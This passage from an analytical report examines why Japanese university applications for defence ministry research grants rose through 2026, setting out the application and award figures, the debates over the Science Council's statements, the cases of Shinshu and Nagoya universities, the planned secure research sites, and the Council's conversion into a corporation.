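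The subcommittee also worried about young scientists, who need publications to get jobs. It wanted funders and universities to make clear how long any limit on publication would last, and to design the system so that it would not disadvantage those involved. It called for guidelines setting out the responsibilities of the government, universities and researchers, and warned that excessive caution in laboratories could itself damage the openness of basic research.

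These recommendations go further than the reply in accepting secrecy. The subcommittee explained how a university might accommodate confidential work. However, it did not limit this advice to military projects, and many civilian projects also involve sensitive information.

The summary mentions neither military research nor the 2017 statement. It gives guidance on where a university should put a laboratory, but no test for whether the university should accept a project that a civilian agency funds and the defence ministry hopes to use.

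## How have researchers and universities responded since?

Opponents of military research have mostly continued to appeal to the 2017 statement. Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's daily, called on universities to return to that statement in an October 2026 editorial, *Stop Deceiving Researchers into Military Mobilisation*, which did not mention the 2022 reply. The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun, a regional daily in Nagano, published an editorial the same month, *Universities and Military Research*, that also did not mention the reply. Both papers treated the 2017 statement as the Council's current position, as the Council had done when it denied that its position had changed.

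Many universities moved the other way. They submitted 11 applications to the defence ministry grant programme in 2022 and 291 in 2026.

### Arguments over the grants

Akahata's best argument is that the government can support civilian research through the education ministry, so the defence ministry must be paying for the sake of its weapons. Sano Masahiro had made much the same point to the 2017 committee. The argument is hard to answer because ATLA itself says it hopes the grants will contribute to future defence research and development.

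Akahata also objects that researchers must let the state use their results free of charge and cannot refuse use by American agencies or arms manufacturers. This objection is weaker, because Japan's Bayh-Dole rule already requires similar free use by the state for research that other ministries commission, and any military can read published papers.

Kodera Takayuki, secretary-general of a coalition of academics against military research, argues that scientists will have to follow the government's wishes once their work depends on the defence budget. China News Service (2026), a state agency, quotes him in a report on the grants. In its briefing on the 2026 call for proposals, ATLA says that outside experts will assess the projects, and repeats its promises not to interfere in the research or restrict publication.

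Those promises address interference during a project, but the ministry still chooses the subjects. ATLA's draft list for 2026 has 23 themes, starting with AI and including the control of several drones at once, high-power lasers and hypersonic technology. A scientist who is short of money has a reason to move towards one of these subjects even if no official interferes.

Akahata also fears that universities will come to rely on the grants and give up on getting more civilian funding. So far the government has promised both the grants and more civilian funding. Its draft innovation strategy for 2026 included substantial increases in ordinary research grants and in core funding for national universities, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan’s strategy draft urges creation of hubs of industry, government, academia* (2026).

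The case for applying is mostly practical. The programme offers up to ¥2 billion over five years for a large project and up to ¥13 million a year for the smallest kind, according to ATLA's outline. Nakajima Tetsuhiko, an emeritus professor at Nagoya University, told the Asahi newspaper that scientists found the defence ministry's money very attractive because their universities were under financial pressure, according to China News Service. A chemist studying gas storage might do the same experiments for the education ministry, and can publish them either way. That is a good reason for the chemist to apply, but it does not settle whether a university should help the defence ministry find technologies for its equipment.

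### Applications and awards

ATLA's notice on applications in fiscal 2025 gives the figures for the programme's first eleven years. ATLA counted 23 university applications in 2023, though some press reports put the number at 28. The 2026 application figures come from the Shinano Mainichi, and the 2026 budget from Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

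| Fiscal year | Universities | Public institutes and companies | Total | Budget (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 | 109 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 | 44 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 | 104 | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 61 | 73 | 10.1 |
| 2019 | 9 | 92 | 101 | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 111 | 120 | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 79 | 91 | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 91 | 102 | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 96 | 119 | 11.2 |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 | 203 | 10.4 |
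| 2025 | 123 | 217 | 340 | 11.4 |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | 560 | about 12.9 |

University applications fell by 60 per cent in 2016, before the Council issued its statement, and applications from everyone else fell just as steeply. The Council's influence is easier to see in 2017, when the budget rose about eighteenfold. Public institutes and companies submitted nearly four times as many applications as in 2016, but universities, which had just received the statement, submitted one fewer.

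The pattern has reversed since 2022. By 2026, applications from public institutes and companies had roughly tripled, while those from universities had risen 26-fold to just over half the total.

On 20 October 2026 the ministry announced 47 awards. Universities lead 30 of the projects, public institutes 11 and companies six. The university awards went to 19 institutions, and 11 of these, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio, had never won one before. Akita University will study protective coatings that stay stable at high temperatures, for aircraft engines and satellites, and Gifu University will work on light, strong carbon fibre composites for drones.

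About 8 per cent of applicants won an award in 2026, down from 14 per cent in 2025. The ministry made 49 awards in 2025, 20 of them to universities.

Many universities have still not applied. By Akahata's count, 40 national universities, about half of the total, had applied at least once by October 2026.

### Shinshu and Nagoya

Shinshu University, in Nagano, used to bar its researchers from applying, because the military might use their results. It dropped the ban in November 2025 and won three awards in the next round, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure.

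The university says it reviewed the applications strictly. The Shinano Mainichi complains that the procedure is unclear and that the university's leaders rushed the decision without engaging with the staff and students who opposed it.

A review is closer to the text of the 2017 statement than the ban was. But until Shinshu explains its procedure, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers asked why the defence ministry wanted a better way to store fuel.

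Nagoya University's Peace Charter of 1987 rejects research for the purpose of war, but the university won an award for a project on next-generation communications. Globe (2026), a Chinese state magazine, describes the project as work on high-power transistors for millimetre waves, a band of very short radio waves.

At a protest meeting in Nagoya, the emeritus professor Yasukawa Junosuke blamed the charter itself, China Central Television (2026) reported. He said its drafters had left out the university's part in the war, when it let students as young as 19 or 20 graduate early so they could be sent to fight. In his view, a university that had never faced this history was always likely to give way.

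That may explain a lack of resolve, but a simpler weakness is that the charter restricts research by its purpose and fails to specify whose purpose counts. A team that designs transistors can honestly say that it has no warlike purpose, though the ministry paying for them may have one. Sano drew this distinction in 2017.

Universities find it harder to control participation in the K Program through their own rules, because a ban on defence ministry money does not cover JST grants.

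### Why applications rose

Defence minister Koizumi Shinjiro welcomed the 2026 figures and wrote on X that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed, according to J-CAST News (2026). Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also points to shifting attitudes, along with financial pressure and geopolitical instability. It reports that experts are warning researchers not to give up academic freedom.

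The size of the grant budget explains very little of the change in university applications. The budget was ¥11 billion in 2017, when applications stagnated, and ¥11.4 billion in 2025, when they nearly tripled.

Changes to the programme explain more of the rise in applications. In 2025 ATLA began to subsidise researchers' own projects alongside the research it commissions, and made more use of multi-year contracts. In 2026 it added medicine and medical engineering. Of that year's 47 awards, 14 were subsidies and 11 were for medical research, more than for any other field. A ministry official credited the rise to the ministry's promotion of the programme. The changes and the promotion probably helped in 2025 and 2026, but university applications had already doubled in 2023 and again in 2024.

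Shrinking core funding gives scientists a motive to apply. Akahata puts the cut in national universities' core grants since the early 2000s at 13 per cent. But universities were already short of money when they were submitting about ten applications a year, so the cut doesn't explain the timing well. Recent rises in costs fit the timing better. China News Service cites an Asahi estimate that the real value of state funding has at least halved in ten years, after accounting for the weak yen and more expensive materials. That decline seems too large for institutions that pay their staff in yen, but laboratories that import equipment and reagents are certainly paying more.

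Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have made defence research more acceptable. In a Cabinet Office survey of late 2022, 83.6 per cent of 1,602 respondents approved of using advanced technology for defence. Such support makes it easier for a university president to lift a ban. But a single survey does not show whether opinion had changed, and this one covered the general public, whose views may differ from those of scientists.

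The Council's reply is the most contested explanation for the record number of applications. Matsuoka Misato, an associate professor at Teikyo University, told the South China Morning Post that the Council's position on dual-use technology had become more measured since 2022. Vesti (2026), a Russian state broadcaster, relayed the comment and presented this change as the reason for the record.

The dates support that claim only modestly. In 2023, the first round after the reply, universities submitted 23 applications, as many as in 2016. The steepest rise came two and three years later. The reply could still have contributed, because universities change their rules slowly and an administrator who wanted to lift a ban could have used it to defend the decision. University committee minutes that cite the reply would be much better evidence.

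Applications are also a poor measure of what scientists think. When a university lifts a ban, applications jump even if nobody has changed their mind, because researchers who already wanted to apply now can. Most plausibly, long-standing money problems made researchers want the funding, and easier terms and the end of bans like Shinshu's then led more of them to apply. The figures don't show how much each factor contributed, or whether the reply sped up the process.

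### The science plan and "off-campus" research

The government has meanwhile made security part of its science policy. On 27 March 2026, ministers adopted the seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which guides policy for five years. According to a May editorial in Akahata, the plan describes science and technology as an indispensable foundation for achieving national security goals. It also calls for ministries to promote the defence ministry's grant programme so that university researchers can join without hesitation. Akahata objected that the education ministry would thus be pressing military research on staff and students.

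The Integrated Innovation Strategy, which ministers approved on 14 July, contains more specific plans. According to the Yomiuri's account of the draft, the government wants national research institutes such as Riken to host centres by fiscal 2030 where academics and companies work together on AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. It also plans bases for defence research with "off-campus" facilities. In *Can Research Stay Free and Transparent?*, the science journalist Suda Momoko (2026) explains that these are areas where access to rooms and information is strictly controlled, and compares them to islands within otherwise open institutions.

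The government wants to protect sensitive work from cyberattacks and leaks, which an ordinary university department is poorly equipped to do. Keeping sensitive projects in one secure building could also help the rest of the campus, because the university would have less reason to exclude foreign students from ordinary laboratory meetings, as some of Aizawa Kiyoharu's colleagues had considered doing. In 2023, the Council's subcommittee recommended off-campus laboratories for confidential research in general, not specifically for defence.

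Suda worries that academics who enter these sites will have to follow different rules from those on campus, making research less free and open. Doctoral students would be especially vulnerable, because a student whose thesis depended on work inside a secure site might be unable to publish it or discuss it with others in the department.

Secure sites are an extra option for scientists if the best computers and most of the money for AI remain on the open campus. If these move to the secure sites, a young AI researcher may have little choice but to work there. The planned expansion of ordinary research grants therefore matters as much to academic freedom as the rules of the secure sites.

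Nikkei gave more detail of the defence ministry's plans on 10 November, reporting that the government wanted permanent defence research bases at universities and other institutions by 2031, to apply AI and space technology to military equipment. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, relayed the report and quoted Hibi Yoshitaka, a professor of literature at Nagoya University, who wrote that such a plan would have been unimaginable not long ago.

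On 26 November Akahata reported on a second plan, under which the ministry wants to commission research on particular defence problems from fiscal 2027. The programme is provisionally named the Defence Problem-Solving Research Programme. Universities would do the basic research, and companies would then develop the results for use in equipment. ATLA's model is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University in the United States, which did basic research for the radar antennas on Aegis warships. Akahata also reported that people without a security clearance, which requires a government background check and gives access to secrets, could not enter the planned research bases. It considers this a threat to university autonomy.

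Under this programme the ministry would set the research problem itself, whereas the existing grants let scientists propose their own projects within broad themes. The ministry can describe the grant-funded work as basic research with civilian uses, but research under the new programme would have a direct military aim, which is the clearest of the three kinds of military security research that the Council named in 2017. A university would not have to guess how the research might later be used, so the difficulty that Kajita stressed in 2022 would hardly arise.

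### The Council becomes a corporation

As these plans took shape, parliament passed a new Science Council of Japan Act in June 2025, and on 1 October 2026 the Council changed from a state body to a separate corporation.

The Council now chooses its own members, so a prime minister can no longer reject its nominees, as Suga did in 2020. But the prime minister appoints the auditors who inspect the Council's work and the members of a committee that evaluates it. The Shinano Mainichi argues that incorporation has therefore given the government more room to intervene in a body whose independence the old law guaranteed. Whether the Council ends up more or less independent will depend on how the government uses its new powers, for instance if the Council criticises the secure research sites.

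The Shinano Mainichi also traces the change to the 2017 statement, which it says led the government and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party to put open pressure on the Council. Inoue's request in 2020 and Kobayashi Takayuki's questions in 2022 give this some support, because they show that ministers disliked the Council's position while they were considering its reform. They do not prove that ministers reformed the Council because of that position.

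The newspaper also links the weakening of the Council to the spread of applications for defence money. Incorporation itself cannot have caused the rise, because the 2025 round closed on 21 May, three weeks before parliament passed the law, and the 2026 round closed more than four months before the law took effect. The reform could have contributed earlier if years of dispute over the Council's future made universities less willing to rely on its advice.
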